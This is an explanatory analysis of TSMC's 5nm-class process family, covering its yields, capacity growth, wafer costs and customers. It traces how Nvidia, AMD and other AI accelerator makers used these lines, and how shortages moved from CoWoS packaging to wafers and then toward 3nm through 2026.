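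Nvidia doesn't say why it leaves these parts off, but the usual reason is to salvage partly defective chips. Willison's *100x Defect Tolerance* explains that Nvidia can still sell a chip as an H100 with up to 12 defective units. Chip makers have done this for decades. In 2006, Intel sold dual-core processors with one bad core as single-core ones.

Salvage may also rescue dies that have no defects. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* notes that small variations between transistors can make part of a chip too slow even if nothing is broken. Nvidia could switch off the slowest or leakiest units on such a die. If a die has more than 132 good units, Nvidia has to turn some off anyway so that all H100s of that version perform alike.

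Twelve spare units are plenty for the expected number of defects. Cerebras counts 72 H100-sized dies per wafer rather than 63, and calculates that they would have 59 defects in total, an average of fewer than one per die. A defect in a circuit that has no spare, such as the links between units, is a greater danger.

The number of dies Nvidia can salvage depends on how much of the chip has spares, which Nvidia has not published. Each compute unit must be smaller than the 6.2 square millimetres Cerebras gives, because 144 units of that size would cover 893 square millimetres, more than the whole die. If Nvidia could work around any defect in half of the die, for example, only the other half would have to be free of defects, and at 0.1 defects per square centimetre the yield would rise from 47% to 67%. If it could work around defects in three-quarters of the die, the yield would rise to 82%.

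### Fab 18 and the growth in capacity

TSMC built Fab 18, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, to make N5 wafers. It broke ground in January 2018 and a year later began installing more than 1,300 machines, which took eight months. Volume production started in the second quarter of 2020. *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC said the factory could process more than one million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month. Patel and Ahmad put the planned output of the first three phases at over 80,000 a month. TSMC said it would invest more than 500 billion New Taiwan dollars, about $17 billion, in those phases.

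TSMC expected N5 to make up 11% of its 2020 output at 16nm and below, or about a quarter as many wafers as its 7nm processes. At the time, it planned to raise N5 production to twice the 2020 level in 2021 and three times that level in 2022.

By June 2021 TSMC had shipped 500,000 N5 wafers and raised its capacity plans. Frumusanu reported that the company now expected to at least double its 2020 capacity in 2021, add 75% in 2022 and reach four times the 2020 level by 2023. The new plan put 2022 capacity at about 3.5 times the 2020 level, up from three times in the earlier plan, and left growth of only about 14% for 2023.

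The supply of EUV scanners was one limit on expansion. In late 2019 Cutress cited reports that ASML planned to build 25 to 27 in 2020, against demand for at least 50. TSMC said in 2021 that it owned half of the world's EUV machines and had processed 65% of all EUV wafers, so it was processing more wafers per machine than its rivals. But EUV masks wore out or needed repair sooner than immersion masks, which reduced production time. TSMC expected to close most of that gap during 2021.

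TSMC gave its N5 capacity plans as multiples of the 2020 level, so the monthly totals come from outside estimates. The Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes put capacity at 120,000 wafers per month in early 2022, rising to 150,000 by the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Boost 4nm & 5nm Output by 25%* (2022). Zafar's *TSMC Boosts 5nm Production To 150,000 Wafers/Month Amidst Strong Demand* relays the same report, so the two articles count as one source. Patel and Ahmad estimated "well over" 120,000 wafers per month for 2022.

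These estimates fit TSMC's statements fairly well. If 120,000 to 150,000 wafers per month was 3.5 times the 2020 level, then capacity in 2020 was about 34,000 to 43,000 per month. Shipping 500,000 wafers in a little over a year is about 40,000 a month. On the same basis, the planned capacity for 2023 was between 137,000 and 171,000 a month. TSMC put its total capacity at 15 to 16 million wafers in 2022, so the N5 family was about a tenth of the company's production.

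### Apple, Huawei and AMD

Apple and Huawei had both committed to N5 wafers for 2020, which made the timing ideal for such a large expansion, according to Patel and Ahmad. Apple used N5 for the A14 in the iPhone 12 line and for the M1, its first Mac processor. Huawei used it for the Kirin 9000 in its Mate 40 phones.

Huawei soon lost access to N5. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to require a US licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. TSMC could finish wafers already in production and ship them until mid-September, when it stopped supplying Huawei. Huawei had to rely on the Kirin 9000s it had already received, and Apple had N5 almost to itself for the rest of the year.

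This makes it possible to check TSMC's wafer count. A wafer has room for about 730 dies the size of the A14, of which about 670 would work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. If all 500,000 wafers had carried A14s, they would have produced about 335 million good chips. The real total must be lower because some wafers carried the larger M1, but the result agrees with Frumusanu's estimate of a few hundred million.

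| Chip | Launch | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A14 and M1 | 2020 | N5 |
| Huawei Kirin 9000 | 2020 | N5 |
| Apple A15 | 2021 | N5P, by most accounts |
| Apple M2 | 2022 | N5P, by most accounts |
| Apple A16 | 2022 | N4 |
| AMD Zen 4 processors | 2022 | N5, with a 6nm die for input and output |
| AMD RDNA 3 graphics chips | 2022 | N5, with 6nm memory dies, in the larger models |
| AMD Zen 5 processors | 2024 | N4P for most models |

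AMD's designs limit how much N5 silicon each product needs. A Zen 4 processor combines one or more small N5 dies, which hold the cores, with a separate die made on the cheaper 6nm process. The memory and analog circuits on that die would have gained little from N5. The larger RDNA 3 graphics chips use a similar split.

In late 2022, Patel and Ahmad mentioned rumours that AMD would either keep Zen 5 in the N5 family or move it to N3E. AMD ended up using both generations, with N4P for its desktop and standard server processors and a 3nm-class process for its densest server processors.

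By early 2022 customers were competing for capacity. MediaTek was using both N5 and N4 for phone chips, and Nvidia was preparing the H100. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD and Nvidia had each spent billions of dollars to reserve production, so they had in effect paid for TSMC's new capacity months before it opened. According to DigiTimes, Nvidia and Qualcomm also wanted TSMC's 4nm processes because Samsung, the main alternative, had yield problems.

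### What a wafer cost

TSMC negotiates wafer prices with each customer and doesn't publish them. Patel and Ahmad reported rumours that N3E wafers cost about 35% more than N5 wafers, and rejected a DigiTimes figure of $20,000 for a 3nm wafer. If they meant that the figure was too high, and the rumours were right, an N5 wafer cost less than about $15,000 in late 2022. This is a rough upper limit, and large customers may have paid considerably less.

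At $15,000 a wafer and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a working phone chip the size of the A14 would cost about $22. A GPU the size of the H100 would cost about $510 if Nvidia could sell only perfect dies, or about $240 if it could salvage every defective die. These figures exclude testing, packaging and memory.

N4 wafers should be cheaper for TSMC to make than N5 wafers because they need fewer masks. Patel and Ahmad therefore dismissed a report, which they traced to Nikkei Asia, that the A16 cost twice as much to make as its predecessor.

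### The dip of 2022–2023

The rush for capacity ended within months. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Leading-Edge Node Utilization Rates Show Sustained Strength* (2025) describes the slump from the third quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023 as an inventory adjustment, in which customers use up chips in stock instead of ordering more. The 5nm and 4nm lines depended heavily on phones, so weak demand for phones left part of their capacity idle.

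Idle capacity is expensive for a foundry because it has to pay for its machines whether or not they are running. Patel and Ahmad estimate that equipment makes up about 80% of the initial cost of a factory. TSMC had also just finished most of the expansion it had planned in 2021.

Apple had begun to put its newest processor only in its Pro phones, which SemiAnalysis' *TSMC's Heroic Assumption* gave as a reason that N3 would ramp up more slowly than N5 had. This kept Apple's cheaper phones on N5-family chips for longer and may have softened the slump, but utilisation of the 5nm and 4nm lines did not start to recover until mid-2023, when orders for AI accelerators began to fill them.

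## Supplying the AI buildout

AI processors are among the largest chips TSMC makes, but supplying them took only a modest part of its 5nm-class output. GPUs were scarce in 2023 because TSMC couldn't package the dies fast enough, though the lines that made them had spare capacity. Wafers also became scarce around 2025, when AI chips, phone chips and other processors filled the same lines.

### How many wafers Nvidia needed

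A wafer holds about 63 H100 dies, 47% of them free of defects. Nvidia therefore gets about 30 GPUs per wafer if it sells only perfect dies, or about 57 if salvaging defective dies raises the saleable share to 90%. A million H100s need 18,000 to 34,000 wafers. At 120,000 wafers per month, the outside estimate for early 2022, the N5 family's lines produce that many in four to nine days.

Each Blackwell GPU needs two dies, and only about 60 dies fit on a wafer. If the same shares of dies are saleable, a million GPUs require 37,000 to 71,000 wafers, or 9 to 18 days of output.

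TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company shipped 6 million Blackwell units over the previous four quarters and 4 million Hopper units before that. Huang also expected the total to reach 20 million. According to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025*, that forecast runs to the end of 2026, excludes China and includes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Rubin is a 3nm product, so not all of the 20 million units would belong to the N5 family.

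The wafer total depends on whether "GPU" here means a package or a single die, and Nvidia's revenue figures suggest a die. Nvidia earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs and expected $500 billion from 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, which is $25,000 each either way. A Blackwell package has twice as much processor silicon as an H100 and more memory, so it's unlikely to bring in the same amount. Huang had also said in March 2025 that Nvidia would count each die as a GPU.

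| Shipments | Dies | Wafers needed | Share of one year's output at 120,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million Hopper | 4 million | 70,000–135,000 | 5–9% |
| 6 million Blackwell, if Nvidia counts dies | 6 million | 111,000–213,000 | 8–15% |
| 6 million Blackwell, if Nvidia counts packages | 12 million | 222,000–426,000 | 15–30% |

Nvidia sold the Hopper GPUs over more than two years, so their real share of output was smaller than the table shows. An earlier Blackwell figure is probably a count of orders, not shipments. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year* reported in March 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million to the four largest American cloud companies. Blackwell production had begun to ramp up only a few months before, so Nvidia probably hadn't shipped more than half of October's total by then.

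### Packaging and memory ran short first

TSMC finishes most AI processors with CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. It makes a base with very fine wiring, places the processor dies and stacks of HBM side by side on it, and mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage on CoWoS capacity, saying "It is not the shortage of AI chips." Shilov reported that TSMC expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. TechPowerUp, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs.

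This is consistent with the spare capacity on TSMC's 5nm and 4nm lines at the time. If more wafers would have meant more GPUs, TSMC would have had no reason to leave those lines partly idle.

By a rough calculation, a million H100s would take about a month to package at the rate expected for the end of 2024, compared with roughly a week to print. The base has to hold both the processor and its memory. If it has twice the area of an H100 die, about 27 fit on a wafer, so a million H100s need about 37,000 packaging wafers. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times expected TSMC's CoWoS output to pass 36,000 wafers per month by the end of 2024, according to TweakTown's *TSMC's 5nm, 3nm production lines remain 'fully loaded' in 1H 2025*.

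In 2023 the gap was wider. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports TSMC's figure of 80% annual growth in CoWoS capacity from 2022 to 2027. Counting back from 36,000 wafers per month at that rate gives about 11,000 at the end of 2022, when packaging a million H100s would have taken more than three months. TSMC planned to expand its N5 and N3 capacity by 25% a year over the same five years. CoWoS capacity would grow about nineteenfold and N5 and N3 capacity only threefold, as one would expect if packaging started much further behind.

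HBM was also in short supply. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, said in May 2024 that it had sold all of that year's HBM and almost all of the next year's. This doesn't show how many GPUs the shortage held back, because a sold-out supply could be any number of stacks. But the amount of HBM per GPU was rising, from 80 GB in an H100 to up to 192 GB in a B200.

In August 2024, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that Hopper supply had improved but that demand for Blackwell was "well above supply" and would remain so into 2025, CIO Dive reported.

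### Other companies' accelerators

Nvidia's main competitors used the same process family. AMD, Microsoft and Meta have each named the process behind their chips. Google and Amazon have disclosed less, so the entries for their chips are outside estimates and less certain.

| Accelerator | Year | Process | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 5nm compute dies on 6nm base dies | AMD |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | 2023 | 5nm | Microsoft |
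| Meta MTIA, second generation | 2024 | 5nm | Meta |
| Google TPU v5e and v5p | 2023 | 5nm-class | Outside estimates |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 5nm-class | Outside estimates |

Customers who wanted to avoid the wait for Nvidia's chips therefore often ended up waiting for other chips made at the same factory. Most of these chips also use HBM and CoWoS, though Meta's uses ordinary memory and needs neither.

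TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of how much the N5 family depended on AI. The *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put AI accelerators at a "high-teens" percentage of the company's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or about $21–23 billion. The 5nm processes brought in 36% of wafer revenue, or about $37 billion. If all the accelerator revenue had come from 5nm-class wafers, it would have made up about 60% of the family's revenue.

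The true share must be lower, since some accelerators used other processes and the accelerator total probably includes packaging. TSMC earned a little over $12 billion from packaging. If all of that came from accelerators, their wafers accounted for only about a quarter of the family's revenue. Much of the rest came from chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

### Why Blackwell stayed on a 4nm-class process

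TSMC had been making 3nm chips since late 2022, more than a year before Nvidia announced Blackwell. In its descriptions of Blackwell, Nvidia names 4NP as the process but doesn't explain the choice, so the proposed reasons are inferences.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple* argues that Nvidia has historically waited for a process to mature. The record supports this, since the A100 used N7 in the year that Apple moved to N5. Maturity could mean several things, most obviously yield. TSMC later claimed that N3E's defects fell as fast as N5's had. If so, N3E's yield would have been good enough for a large GPU by 2024, but Nvidia couldn't have known this when it chose 4NP. TSMC says that it now works with customers at least two to three years ahead, so Nvidia probably made that choice in 2021 or 2022.

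Capacity is at least as good an explanation for why Nvidia kept Blackwell on a process in the N5 family. Tom's Hardware cites reports that TSMC's first 3nm process had reached about 60,000 wafers per month by the end of 2023, and Counterpoint Research attributes the early demand mainly to Apple's phone processors and to chips for PCs. Printing 6 million Blackwell-sized dies in a year takes 9,000 to 18,000 wafers a month, or 15–30% of that capacity. The same number of wafers was a much smaller share of the N5 family's output. Staying on a related process may also have let Nvidia reuse more of its existing circuit blocks.

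### Blackwell's faulty mask

Nvidia had a production problem even with the older process. On 3 August 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report in The Information that design flaws would delay Blackwell. The report relied on two unnamed people who helped produce the chip and its servers.

Nvidia confirmed part of this at the end of the month. In a written statement quoted by Fierce Sensors, Kress said that Nvidia had changed "the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". She didn't specify there which layers Nvidia changed. Quartz reported that Huang told analysts the chip had needed no functional changes. Any such mask change takes time, because TSMC has to make new masks and then run wafers through the remaining steps of a process with about 5,000 steps.

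Huang was blunter in October, when he said that the chip worked but a design flaw had made the yield low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia’s design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). He dismissed reports of tension with TSMC as "fake news" and credited the foundry with helping Nvidia recover. He also said the launch was hard because a Blackwell computer needs seven new types of chip, and Nvidia had to bring all of them into production at once (HotHardware, *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*).

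The length of the delay depends on which promise you measure from. Nvidia had said in the spring that Blackwell would start shipping in its second quarter, which ended in July. It shipped samples that quarter, but production was not due to ramp up until the fourth quarter, which began at the end of October. Fortune (2024) described this as the late end of an earlier plan to ship in the second half of the year. Measured from the spring promise, volume shipments slipped by up to two quarters, consistent with The Information's "three months or more".

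Low yield means that Nvidia needs more wafers for the same number of GPUs, but volumes in 2024 were too small for this to strain TSMC's lines. Commercial Times expected Nvidia to have 200,000 B200s by the end of the year. Those would take 7,000 to 14,000 wafers at normal yields, and even at half that yield they would have used at most about a week's output.

### When wafers became scarce

The first reports of full production lines date from late 2024. Commercial Times expected orders for AI chips to push the 5nm lines above 100% of capacity in the first half of 2025, normally a slack season. It named phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek as the other source of demand. TweakTown's *TSMC's entire 3nm and 5nm production expected to be '100% booked'* reported that Commercial Times again predicted full use of the 3nm and 5nm lines in the first half of 2026, with prices rising by 5–10% for wafers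 and 15–20% for CoWoS.

These are press forecasts based on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with what TSMC itself soon said. In October 2025 C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said that AI demand was stronger than TSMC had thought three months earlier and called the numbers "insane", according to the transcript of the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). According to VectorShift's summary of the call, capacity was very tight for both wafers and packaging.

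In January 2026 an analyst asked Wei whether a lack of electricity would hold back AI data centres. Wei replied that cloud companies had told him to worry about silicon first, and later in the call said the bottleneck was "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". This reversed Liu's 2023 diagnosis of the bottleneck.

Wei was referring to TSMC's advanced wafers in general, and N3 was probably in shorter supply than N5, since TSMC was already converting N5 capacity to N3. Full order books can also exaggerate a shortage, because customers who fear one tend to ask for more than they need. Wei made this point in July 2026, joking that every customer's forecast was true but the total was not.

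TSMC's lines were full even though Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs needed only 8–15% of a year's output. TSMC had sized the lines years earlier for phones and PCs as well, and a modest new order can fill a factory that is already busy. The new orders also grew quickly. TSMC expected its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

TSMC couldn't respond quickly either. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected the $52–56 billion that TSMC then planned to invest in 2026 to add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. He hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC had to increase output from its existing machines.

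Commercial Times had expected CoWoS packaging capacity to exceed 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. In July 2026, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging supply was still so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

### From Tainan to Arizona

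Most of the N5 family's capacity is at Fab 18 in Tainan, which has four sections for N5 and four for N3. An earthquake or power failure there could interrupt both of the processes that AI accelerators rely on most. TSMC is splitting N2 production between two cities from the start, which reduces this risk for later chips.

The main alternative for N5-family wafers is TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, which began volume production with N4 in the last quarter of 2024. Wei said in January 2026 that its defect density was almost equal to Taiwan's, and TSMC planned to raise its N4 capacity that year to 1.8 times the previous level.

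In October 2025 Huang and TSMC executives signed the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States. Peddie's *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out* reports that the Arizona plant made it with 4NP, so TSMC had brought Nvidia's custom process to Arizona as well as the standard N4.

The dies on a printed wafer must still be packaged before they can work as GPUs. The account of the ceremony leaves out where this would happen, but it was almost certainly in Taiwan. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to start building its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, and all 11 of the packaging plants that Tom's Hardware lists are in Taiwan. American wafers therefore made Nvidia less dependent on Tainan for printing, but the dies still had to cross the Pacific to be packaged.

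### The position in late 2026

New accelerators have largely moved from the N5 family to 3nm. Counterpoint Research lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v8 and Amazon's Trainium 3 as 3nm chips, and AMD has moved the compute dies of its newest accelerators to 3nm too. The shortage has also shifted to 3nm. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers per month in the second quarter and reported that this was still too little. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that 3nm was still short in September, with Amazon taking a growing share.

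TSMC has responded in part by converting 5nm lines to 3nm. Wei confirmed in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was converting tools in Tainan, and repeated this in July. The conversion is fairly cheap because N3 uses 85–90% of the same tools as N5 and the N3 and N5 lines share a site. TSMC is also building new 3nm factories, but the first of them, in Tainan, won't reach volume production until the first half of 2027. In October it announced another 3nm factory for 2028, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*.

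TSMC hasn't said how many 5nm wafers it has given up. According to Taiwanese reports cited in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), 3nm capacity will grow from 120,000–130,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. Some of the increase comes from converted lines and some from getting more wafers out of existing tools.

If the N5 family had capacity for 120,000 to 150,000 wafers per month in 2022, and combined N5 and N3 capacity has grown by 25% a year since, the total is now about 290,000 to 370,000. Subtracting 180,000 for 3nm leaves very roughly 110,000 to 190,000 for the N5 family. It has probably lost capacity since its peak but may well still have as much as in 2022.

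TSMC's revenue also shows a slow decline in the family's share rather than a collapse:

| Quarter | TSMC revenue | 5nm share of wafer revenue | 3nm share of wafer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $33.1 billion | 37% | 23% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $33.7 billion | 35% | 28% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $35.9 billion | 36% | 25% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $40.2 billion | 33% | 30% |

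Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the 5nm family's share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell by four percentage points, but the company's total revenue grew by more than a fifth. If wafers made up a constant part of that total, the family's revenue rose by about 8%. The family was still TSMC's largest source of wafer revenue six years after N5 entered production. It is used for Nvidia's Blackwell processors and graphics chips and most of AMD's Zen 5 line, and it includes the N4 wafers made in Arizona.
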